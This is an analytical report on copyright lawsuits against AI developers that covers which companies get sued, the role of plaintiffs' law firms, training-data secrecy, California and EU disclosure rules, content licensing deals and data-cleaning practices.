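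Ted Entertainment, the YouTube company, sued Amazon between March and June 2026. At the end of August, that was the only suit with Amazon as the main defendant, and no author or book publisher had brought one. Amazon is worth more than $2 trillion, so it would face far more suits if wealth alone determined who gets sued. Publishers may be reluctant to sue because they depend on Amazon to sell so many of their books, just as news sites depended on Google for readers. Amazon may also face fewer suits because its models are less well known than its shop and because it has paid for some of its news content.

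A developer's wealth seems to predict whether it gets sued better than it predicts when. Every notable US company on Lee's October 2025 list has now been sued at least once. xAI had been worth tens of billions of dollars for a year before anyone sued it over training.

### Plaintiffs who sue many companies

Many of the 125 suits come from plaintiffs who have sued more than one developer. Ted Entertainment has brought seven, against Nvidia, ByteDance, Meta, Snap, Amazon, OpenAI and Apple. Austin Beaulier, who makes 3D models, has sued Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and the games company Roblox. He argues that the developers should have kept the "NoAI" labels on works from Sketchfab, a site for sharing 3D models, because the labels count as copyright information.

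All eleven of those suits are against large developers, although small research groups can use the same public collections of videos and 3D models. This is some of the better evidence for the wealth explanation, because the plaintiffs bring similar claims and could sue anyone who used the material. But their choice also depends on who is known to have used it, and companies are more likely than students to attract attention.

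Carreyrou's group sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity in one complaint. It was the first suit by authors against Perplexity, which responded that it doesn't index books. The writers had opted out of the Bartz settlement and did not propose a class, so any award will go only to them, their lawyers and perhaps their publishers.

In March 2026 the publisher of the Chicken Soup for the Soul series, another opt-out plaintiff, sued eight companies over hundreds of books. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026), the suit named all the Carreyrou defendants plus Apple and Nvidia.

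Members of the Anthropic settlement class gave up claims only against Anthropic, so they can take the money and still sue other developers, such as Google. Opting out therefore makes sense only if a writer expects to win more from Anthropic than the settlement pays, which is about $3,100 per book. A writer with a 25% chance of winning would need an average award of at least $12,400 per book to match that, before legal fees. An award of that size is well within the statutory range.

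Suing more companies raises the total a plaintiff can win because each company that copied a book owes a separate award. With six defendants, the maximum is $900,000 a book. If the Chicken Soup publisher had 300 registered books and won against all eight companies, it would collect between $1.8 million and $360 million. But these companies copied the books independently, and US courts generally let a plaintiff sue several defendants together only if the claims arise from the same events.

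The joint complaints have started to split up. By the end of August, Lee's map showed separate cases by the Carreyrou group against Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and by the Chicken Soup publisher against Anthropic and Meta. Cognella, an academic publisher, also has a suit against each of those two. The three Grok suits may come from the same plaintiffs. Splitting one complaint into three or four raises the number of suits against large developers without adding plaintiffs.

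Neither list included Amazon, Microsoft or any small company. The plaintiffs named Perplexity, which says it doesn't use books, but not Databricks, whose subsidiary had published the name of a dataset containing pirated books. They seem to have chosen the famous chatbot companies first and then looked for evidence against each one.

### A few law firms

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm in San Francisco has helped bring at least ten of the 125 suits, beginning with one in 2022 over GitHub's coding assistant. It has represented authors suing OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Databricks, Apple and Salesforce. Matthew Butterick, who worked with Saveri on the early suits, later helped bring the Hendrix case against Apple with Keller Rohrback. Keller Rohrback also represents the publishers suing Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book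 publishers* (2026).

In the news cases, the law firm Rothwell Figg filed its fifth and sixth suits on or shortly before 5 December 2025, and four of the six within eight days, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI (Dec. 5, 2025)* (2025). Two other firms, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy and Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, sued Apple and Salesforce within two weeks on behalf of the same novelist, Tasha Alexander.

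A handful of lawyers chose whom to sue in many of the 125 suits, often using the same evidence, so the suits reflect far fewer than 125 independent decisions. If one firm decides that small developers aren't worth suing, this affects a dozen cases. The defence is concentrated too. Latham & Watkins has represented OpenAI, Apple and Anthropic.

A law firm that has brought one such suit can reuse its research, its matching of books to registrations and much of its complaint. If that cuts the cost of the next suit from $10 million to $6 million, the firm needs a defendant that can pay $96 million instead of $160 million. Smaller companies should therefore gradually become worth suing as firms gain experience. So far, though, the large developers' share has risen slightly, perhaps because some rich companies were still easy to sue.

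New law firms are still bringing these cases. In June 2026 Platkin LLP, which a former New Jersey attorney general had founded that year, filed its first suit of this kind, against OpenAI and Microsoft on behalf of nearly 400 local newspapers, according to Copyhype (2026). Few small papers could have afforded such a case alone. The New York Times had sued the same two companies two and a half years earlier.

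Some publishers have started to sue the companies that supply AI developers with content. News Corp sued Brave, and the New York Times and a group of regional papers followed in the autumn of 2026. The Times and the regional papers call Brave a "dealer" that scrapes news and sells it to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Brave has much less money than its customers, but stopping it could affect several developers at once, which would make a lawsuit worth the legal fees even if Brave could pay no damages.

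### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies had been sued in the US by the end of August 2026, in 3 of the 125 suits. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax over Hailuo, a video generator that the company had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". A federal judge in Los Angeles has since found their claims plausible. Musicians sued Kunlun Tech, and Ted Entertainment sued ByteDance, which owns TikTok. EVOX also sued ByteDance in October.

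All three companies sell consumer products in the United States. Alibaba and DeepSeek appear in no case name, although many American developers use their open-weight language models. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model describes processing 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from the shadow library Anna's Archive. This is clear evidence for an American author to cite, but the suits over Anna's Archive have been against Nvidia, Meta and others.

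Few Chinese developers have been sued in the United States, and their location explains this better than secrecy or lack of money. US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that happens entirely abroad, so a developer that downloaded its books and trained its models in China has a strong defence even without arguing fair use. A plaintiff who won anyway would have trouble collecting, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American money judgments. ByteDance is a more practical target, probably because it has business and assets in the United States.

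A rich company can be effectively judgment-proof if US courts can't reach its money. This supports a narrower version of the wealth explanation, that lawyers look for money a US court can make a defendant pay.

### What the count leaves out

Large developers train more models, copy more works and have more users than small ones, so they might attract most of the suits even if plaintiffs never considered money.

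Meta has been sued sixteen times, by novelists, academic publishers, YouTube creators, a magazine company, a 3D artist and an adult film studio, each of which found a different kind of work in Meta's data or downloads. Suno, which trains on music, has been sued six times, by owners of music. Meta has been sued more often partly because it has copied from more industries.

The number of works copied can't fully explain which developers are sued, though. EleutherAI copied the same books as Apple and Salesforce, and made them available to thousands of people. If each owner of a book in The Pile were equally likely to sue anyone who copied it, EleutherAI would have been sued more often than either company.

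Comparing how often large and small developers are sued would require a list of everyone who has trained a model, and nobody publishes one. Rough estimates are possible for some groups. Every US company that Lee considers notable has been sued, but he may consider a company notable partly because somebody might sue it. An estimated 1,900 people or groups downloaded the RedPajama dataset, on the earlier assumption of 100 downloads each. Authors have sued six companies over it (Databricks, Salesforce, Apple, Together, Snowflake and Adobe), which is about 0.3%. The rate among those who trained a model on it must be higher, since many people download a dataset and never use it.

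OpenAI has been sued more than any other developer, but its number of suits per user doesn't stand out. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Suno said a month later that nearly 100 million people had made music with its service. By those figures, OpenAI has faced about three suits per 100 million users and Suno about six. The gap would be wider if OpenAI's figure, like Suno's, included everyone who had ever used the service.

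The number of suits also rises much more slowly than a developer's wealth. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, had one suit for every $74 billion of value, while Suno, valued at $2.45 billion, had one for every $400 million. If plaintiffs chose defendants in proportion to their money, Suno should have had almost none. Lawyers' fee incentives fit the pattern better, because a lawyer needs a defendant that can pay a few hundred million dollars but gains little from one that could pay a hundred times more.

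## Does saying less about training data protect a developer

Apple and Salesforce made themselves easier to sue by publishing the names of the datasets they trained on. A cautious company could name no datasets, or not release the model at all. Many developers now publish much less about their data than they did in 2020, though few have said they withheld a model to avoid being sued. Saying less makes a suit harder to start, but it has done little to protect the richest companies, because plaintiffs sue them anyway and can then demand their records.

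### Developers publish less than they used to

In 2020 OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's training data, but identified two of the sources only as Books1 and Books2. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said little more than that the training data was publicly available or licensed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published far less about their training data since 2023 than they used to, according to *The Common Pile v0.1*, a paper from EleutherAI, the group behind The Pile. EleutherAI argued that copyright suits had barely changed where companies get their data but had made them much more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that lawsuits kept them from releasing their work on data.

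EleutherAI campaigns for open data and has been sued, so it is well informed but not neutral. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* also reports that companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for sharing less. But that paper came from a meeting EleutherAI organised with Mozilla, so it adds little independent support.

Stanford researchers score large developers on how open they are. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It fell partly because the researchers added questions about how companies acquire data and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies scored poorly on data in all three editions of the index, starting in 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

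Among the six companies scored every year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two to the bottom two. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*). Anthropic rose to second place while authors were suing it, though the index covers much more than training data.

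Competition is the other obvious reason for secrecy. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and safety concerns as its reasons for withholding details, and did not mention lawsuits. Authors first sued OpenAI three months later, although programmers had already sued it over GitHub's coding assistant. Legal risk clearly mattered at Meta, where an employee proposed not disclosing the company's use of Library Genesis, according to messages made public in Kadrey v. Meta. Lawsuits probably sped up a move toward secrecy that competition had already started.

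### Withheld models and open weights

The clearest example of a withheld model is MusicLM, which generated music from written descriptions. Google researchers described it in January 2023. They tested how much it had memorised by giving it the openings of recordings from its training data and comparing its continuations with the real ones. Exact matches were very rare, but about 1% of the continuations were approximate matches. The researchers cited the risk of misappropriating creative work and said they had no plans to release the model.

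Google made a version available through its own app four months later and blocked requests for particular artists. It could block those requests because it kept the weights private.

Other examples of shelved models are hard to find because companies rarely announce them. Lawsuits seem to have discouraged companies from publishing datasets more than from releasing models. OpenAI, the most-sued developer, published the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025. EleutherAI notes that public training datasets have grown much more slowly than the number of public models.

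Publishing weights still carries legal risks that hosting a model avoids. If a court orders a company to stop infringing, the company can filter, retrain or switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Extra downloads would not increase statutory damages, but each one may start its own three-year period for suing, so the developer could still be sued for as long as it offers the file.

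These risks depend on whether a model's weights contain copies of the training works, and courts disagree about that. In November 2025 a judge in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the images it was trained on. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. Both rulings were open to appeal.

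Outsiders can also test published weights for memorised text more thoroughly than they can test a chatbot. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With the weights, a researcher can take a 50-token passage from a book and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 98.6%, it will recite the whole passage about half the time. If each probability is 50%, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion, so a high chance of reciting the passage is strong evidence that the model memorised it. Most chatbots show users only the finished answer, which the company may have filtered.

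In 2025, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this method and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, although most of the models they tested had not memorised most books. In Kadrey, neither side's expert got Llama to reproduce much of any plaintiff's book, so results for one book are a poor guide to another. An author can test an open-weight model without the developer's help.

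### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

Authors sued OpenAI in 2023 without knowing where its book data had come from. Plaintiffs in a US suit can get this information through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before any copyright suit.

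OpenAI's lawyers told the plaintiffs in March 2024 that the company had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handled evidence disputes in the case, noted that these were the only training datasets OpenAI said it had ever deleted, according to LegalReader. In January 2025 one of OpenAI's in-house lawyers testified that lawyers were involved in the decision. OpenAI then refused to explain further, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. In June it tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that did not mention non-use.

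The plaintiffs wanted the lawyers' messages as possible evidence that OpenAI knew its copying was illegal, which would raise the maximum award per book fivefold. In October 2025 Judge Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege arguments (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*). On 24 November she ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion and about Library Genesis, partly because it kept changing its position.

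Judge Stein overturned the November ruling on 6 February 2026. He had told OpenAI at a hearing that its shifting position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But he found that "non-use" was not legal advice, so OpenAI had not disclosed anything confidential by mentioning it. The messages would also have lost their protection if they had furthered a crime, but he agreed with Judge Wang that the plaintiffs had not shown this.

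OpenAI gave up a possible defence to keep those messages private. A court can reduce damages to $200 per work if the defendant proves that it believed in good faith that its copying was lawful. OpenAI promised not to argue this, because doing so would have exposed the lawyers' advice. For 100,000 registered books, the promise raises the lowest possible award from $20 million to $75 million. OpenAI can still argue that the plaintiffs have failed to prove wilfulness.

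OpenAI deleted the two datasets but recovered versions of both and gave them to the plaintiffs, who say these versions are incomplete. Deleting data is riskier when a company already expects a lawsuit, because a court can punish it for destroying evidence.

### When secrecy helps

Secrecy can leave a developer exposed to lawsuits for longer, because the three-year limit on copyright claims often runs from when the owner should have known about the copying. Authors who sue Together now over RedPajama, which was disclosed, may be too late, but authors could hardly have known that their work was in a dataset no one disclosed.

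Secrecy matters most for companies that are barely worth suing. Suppose naming a pirated dataset raises the plaintiffs' chance of recovery from 10% to 25%, with a 25% fee and a $10 million cost, as in the earlier examples.

| What the developer can pay | Lawyers' average fee if it names no dataset | Lawyers' average fee if it names one |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |
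| $1.5 billion | $37.5 million | $93.75 million |

The lawyers would sue the smaller company only if it named the dataset, and the larger one either way.

Secrecy also protects developers better where plaintiffs can't demand a defendant's records as freely as in the United States. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google in Budapest over Gemini's use of its articles, and the court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026, an adviser to the EU court considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He thought the court could answer the questions about Gemini's replies, because Gemini had presumably used the articles to write them. The judges do not have to follow his opinion.

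### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. It covers free systems and anything released since 2022. Developers must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed it, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

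The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), a business that materially modifies someone else's model may also have to comply. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It argues that even a partial list of sources would help rivals choose their own data, and that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which a state has more freedom to require.

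In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law was constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* notes. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry the decision could also weaken other AI transparency laws.

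So far, developers have treated short, general statements as enough to comply with California's training data disclosure law. OpenAI and Anthropic's first statements described their data in broad terms and avoided details of particular datasets (PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026)). OpenAI's statement covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words. xAI's summary, published while the company was challenging the law, also names only broad groups of sources. Authors and publishers still sued over Grok in November.

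### The EU's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must use the Commission's template, which requires them to list large public datasets and the top 10% of domain names scraped, by amount of data collected (PYMNTS).

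Many large developers published no summary of their training data until around the time the European Commission could fine them. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July, days earlier.

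Researchers had found five summaries by mid-January. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 by early August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). According to its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab has now found 80, but it thinks 46 models still lack one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, and ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have published theirs since.

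The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, and the copyright questions went mainly to those that had skipped voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The office can check whether a developer has filled in the summary template properly, but it will not check whether a particular book or article was in the data, so authors still have to prove that in court (Law Society of Ireland, *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*).

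### What a plaintiff could learn from OpenAI's summaries

OpenAI has published both kinds of summary, and the EU version is much longer.

| What a plaintiff would want to know | OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* | OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | All its systems together | GPT-6 Astra and later releases based on it |
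| How much text? | Trillions of tokens of text and other media | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Which public datasets? | None named | Common Crawl, with no version given |
| Which websites? | None named | Types of site, such as patent archives and government resources |
| Any copyrighted material? | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | No direct answer |
| Any licences? | Unspecified partnerships | "Other", in reply to a yes-or-no question about licensing deals |
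| When did OpenAI collect the data? | From about 2018 | Crawled pages from about March 2013 to May 2026 |

Neither detail would let an author trace a book to OpenAI the way authors traced theirs to Apple. Common Crawl is the only dataset OpenAI names, and so many developers use it that admitting they use it adds little risk. Knowing which version OpenAI used would at least let website owners check whether it included their pages.

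Somebody else must have collected the earliest pages, because OpenAI did not exist until December 2015. In the California statement, OpenAI says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, a year after it published GPT-3, though it may have counted only the systems that the law covers. OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018, the year its employee downloaded the Library Genesis books, but nobody could have learned about the books from that date alone.

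None of the training data summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had assessed by August named the websites crawled, although the template requires it. None mentioned a data source that is now the subject of a lawsuit. The lab grades summaries for transparency and for usefulness to rights holders. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 got D and F. One summary from Pleias, a French developer that trains on openly licensed data, got A+ for both.

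Much of the vagueness in EU summaries may be due to the fact that American lawyers can read them too. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion trained on 500,000 pirated books. The largest EU fine for hiding this would be $600 million, while admitting it could cost $1.5 billion at the price Anthropic paid per book. The company would save money by staying vague even if it were certain to be fined, and so far regulators have mostly asked questions. A company with nothing to hide risks less by naming its sources, though it might still want to keep them from competitors.

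### What secrecy costs other people

Researchers need to see training data to study why models memorise text, leak personal information or learn biases. When The Pile was public, they could also train different kinds of model on the same text and compare the results. The dataset later went offline under pressure from rights holders, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

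Secrecy also makes safety claims harder to check. Some companies warn that their models contain too much knowledge about designing weapons of mass destruction, but EleutherAI points out that outsiders can't tell whether these companies removed such material from their training data. AI researchers supporting the California law told the Ninth Circuit that keeping training data secret can also hide benchmark contamination (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). This happens when a model's training data includes the answers to the tests used to measure it.

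Some developers still publish their training data. EleutherAI names the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face, Zyphra and LLM360 as examples, and none of them was a main defendant in the US suits filed by August 2026. A large company can't assume that plaintiffs would treat it the same way.

When developers disclose less, rights holders lose the chance to act before their work goes into a model. A website owner needs to know a crawler's name to block it, and Mistral left that out of its summary. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that the EU template covers only the domains that supplied the most data, so small publishers would gain little even if every developer followed it. A large publisher can sue first and learn the details in discovery, but an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on their drawings usually can't afford to sue and may never find out.

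## Do licences and cleaner data lower the risk

Keeping quiet about training data does little to protect a company that is rich enough for plaintiffs to sue anyway. Such a company can also lower its risk by paying for data or leaving out the material most likely to lead to a suit. Publishers rarely sue developers that pay them, and using lawfully acquired copies avoids the kind of claim that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. But a developer that trains on the open web copies work from millions of owners and can pay only a few of them.

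### Training rights and display rights

A publisher can sell a developer the right to train a model on its articles, which means using them to adjust the model's weights. It can also sell a display right, which lets a chatbot fetch an article when a user asks a question and then quote, summarise or link to it. Training and display involve separate acts of copying, so a licence for one doesn't cover the other or settle a dispute over it.

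Companies rarely publish these contracts, so most of the known prices come from press reports.

| Parties | Signed | Price | Term | Rights made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | $250 million in total | Five years | Display, and use to improve products |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | About $5,000 a book | Three years | Training on selected non-fiction, if the author agrees |
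| Washington Post and OpenAI | April 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Display |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years | Display and training |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Three years | Use in Meta's AI products |
| Nine and Microsoft | July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Display |

Licences are often vague about whether a developer may train on the content. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the company may show News Corp articles in its answers and use them to "enhance its products", which may or may not include training. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that the Washington Post's deal with OpenAI does not mention training, whereas the New York Times let Amazon train on its work. Microsoft's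 agreement with Nine, an Australian publisher, covers snippets, headlines and summaries in its Copilot assistant, according to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026). Meta's July 2026 deal with Newsmax covers both training and answers to users' searches, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026).

Prices depend heavily on the size of the publisher. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI, while the Indian Express Group could get $3 million and the publisher of the Times of India about $5 million, according to reports that Tobitt collected. Some developers pay a flat fee, as Meta does under what the magazine publisher People Inc. calls an "all-you-can-eat" deal (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Others pay by use, including Yahoo, which in November 2026 took the first licence under a collective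 scheme that pays publishers according to how much of their content appears in an answer and whether the answer credits them (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licences, had logged 99 deals by September 2026. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and he now considers training the emphasis in only 40% to 50%. The real decline may be smaller, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly's list covers only public deals. In Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), he quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that companies sign 50 to 100 private deals for each one they announce.

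A shift towards display rights would make commercial sense, because publishers can still withhold new articles but not those that developers have already copied.

### How a licence can weaken a fair use defence

Under the fourth fair use factor, a judge considers how the copying affects the market for the work, including markets that might develop. If publishers routinely sell training rights, a developer that copies without paying appears to deprive them of a fee. A developer that pays one publisher helps to create that market and may weaken its fair use defence against other publishers.

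The argument goes back to American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, a 1994 decision by the federal appeal court in New York. Scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied articles from research journals. Publishers already sold photocopying rights through a collecting agency, the Copyright Clearance Center, and the court counted the lost fees as market harm. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI training.

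Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) notes that Judges Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. The Third Circuit, however, accepted a version of it in the Ross case.

Judge Stein may make the next ruling on the point, and his court in Manhattan has to follow Texaco. But in 2006 the appeal court that decided Texaco allowed a book about the Grateful Dead to reproduce concert posters without a licence, and held that a copyright owner can't take over a transformative market simply by offering licences in it. OpenAI's many licences should therefore matter little if Judge Stein finds that its training was transformative, but they could hurt its defence a lot if he doesn't.

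The deals help publishers argue that developers can license their data. Danielle Coffey, who runs the publishers' trade group, the News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that Meta's deals show that licensing "is, in fact, possible". Anthropic, Hugging Face and others had told the US Copyright Office that no established market existed and that developers could not license data of the quality and quantity they needed (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026, *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). In November 2026 Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*), which will make it harder for the company to repeat that argument.

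### Meta's internal debate

Messages unsealed in the Kadrey case show Meta staff weighing licences against using Library Genesis, as Hershberger (2025) reported in *Meta Documents Suggest Licensing Books Would Preclude Them From Pirating Them*. One employee warned that if Meta licensed even a single book, it could no longer rely on its fair use strategy.

The message overstated the law. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that asking for permission does not count against a later claim of fair use, and one licence would hardly prove that a market exists for every other book. The message is probably more harmful as evidence of wilful infringement, because it suggests that Meta knew it could ask for permission and chose not to, partly to protect a legal argument.

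Judge Chhabria's order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the practical obstacles Meta met when it tried to buy licences. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million, and the company approached several major publishers. Meta found that authors usually held the rights, that publishers with rights had them only for certain regions, and that no organisation licensed them collectively. The talks stalled in spring 2023 and Mark Zuckerberg approved the use of unlicensed material, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge*.

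*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) disputes that Meta had no practical alternative. It argues that Meta did not want to pay, and that Meta could train without the pirated books because it had built "non-LibGen" models. Both sides may be partly right. Spread over 500,000 books, $100 million comes to $200 each, which many authors would have refused.

The risk a licence adds by weakening the defence depends on the damages at stake. The publishers suing OpenAI assert works worth at least $8.1 billion in statutory damages. If one more licence raised their chance of winning by a single percentage point, it would add $81 million to OpenAI's expected damages, more than OpenAI pays News Corp in a year. But developers have already signed about 100 public deals, so one more probably changes the odds by much less. Plaintiffs can also cite rivals' licences against a developer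 that has signed none, so refusing to license makes less sense now than it did in 2023.

A developer can limit the legal risk of licensing by buying only display rights, since a display licence is weak evidence of a market for training licences. This could be another reason training has become less prominent in licensing deals.

### The price of 500,000 books

Books show the costs most clearly, because developers have bought, licensed and pirated them.

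| Way of getting the books | Price per book | Total | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy print copies and scan them | About $20 | $10 million | Lawful copies, but no permission to train |
| License them at the price in a Cambridge University Press example | About $35 | $18 million | Permission to train |
| License them at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 | $2.5 billion | Permission to train for three years |
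| Pirate them and settle as Anthropic did | $3,000 | $1.5 billion | Release from past claims, but no right to keep the pirated files |

The two licence prices are very far apart. A director at Cambridge University Press used the example of a $5 million deal to explain how authors would share the money. Schneider and colleagues divided that sum among the roughly 141,000 books the press published between 2014 and 2024, and calculated that authors, who get 20%, would receive about $7 of the roughly $35 the buyer would pay for each book. HarperCollins sold access to a limited list of non-fiction titles for $5,000 a book, according to press reports, split equally between author and publisher. No developer would pay $5,000 each for 500,000 books, and most of those books' authors would probably accept less.

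At the HarperCollins price, licensing the books in advance would cost $1 billion more than the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid in its settlement for pirating a similar number. The settlement alone therefore doesn't give developers a reason to buy licences at that price, but it does give them a good reason to buy copies of the books. Copies would cost $10 million, so buying them is cheaper on average if the chance of a similar settlement is greater than about 1 in 150.

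Judge Alsup held that Anthropic could scan the print books it had bought because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed, and it did not share the scans outside the company. His ruling on training also covered those scans. If another judge decides that training itself needs permission, a developer that bought all 500,000 books could still owe at least $375 million. Buying copies also works poorly for e-books, which shops usually sell under terms that forbid copying, and it doesn't help with web pages.

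The law firm Ropes & Gray still expects the settlement to encourage licensing. It argues that a developer that hasn't pirated anything can base negotiations on ordinary royalties, while one that pirated books has to start from statutory damages.

### Cleaning data before training

To clean its data, a developer first records where each file came from, when, and on what terms. It also stores a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that identifies exact copies. The developer can then quickly remove everything from one source, or show a court that it bought a particular book. If a book came from a shadow library, the record helps the plaintiffs, who can demand it in discovery. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a developer prove that a book was not in its data without revealing the rest.

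The developer then removes material whose owners have opted out. Many websites use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Opt-outs that software can read have legal force under EU law, but the United States has no equivalent rule. The German suit against LAION concerned the EU rule. In both places, an opt-out on the owner's site does not cover copies on other sites or pages that Common Crawl archived years earlier. Utsunomiya and colleagues want to reverse the default so that developers would need permission for anything not clearly marked as available.

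The pirated books in Books3 also appear in The Pile, RedPajama and SlimPajama, so deleting files named Books3 may not remove them all. Pirated books also turn up in ordinary web crawls. In 2023 the Washington Post analysed C4, a popular dataset made from Common Crawl, and found the pirate site b-ok.org among the 200 websites that contributed the most text. A careful developer therefore blocks pirate sites by address and searches the remaining text for passages from known books.

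Removing duplicates from the training data makes a model less likely to recite it. Software splits each document into short, overlapping runs of words, and when several documents share most of their runs, it keeps only one. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models produced a passage about a thousand times as often if it appeared ten times in the training data rather than once. But deduplication doesn't make a pirated book lawful, and authors are suing over the books left in SlimPajama, a deduplicated dataset.

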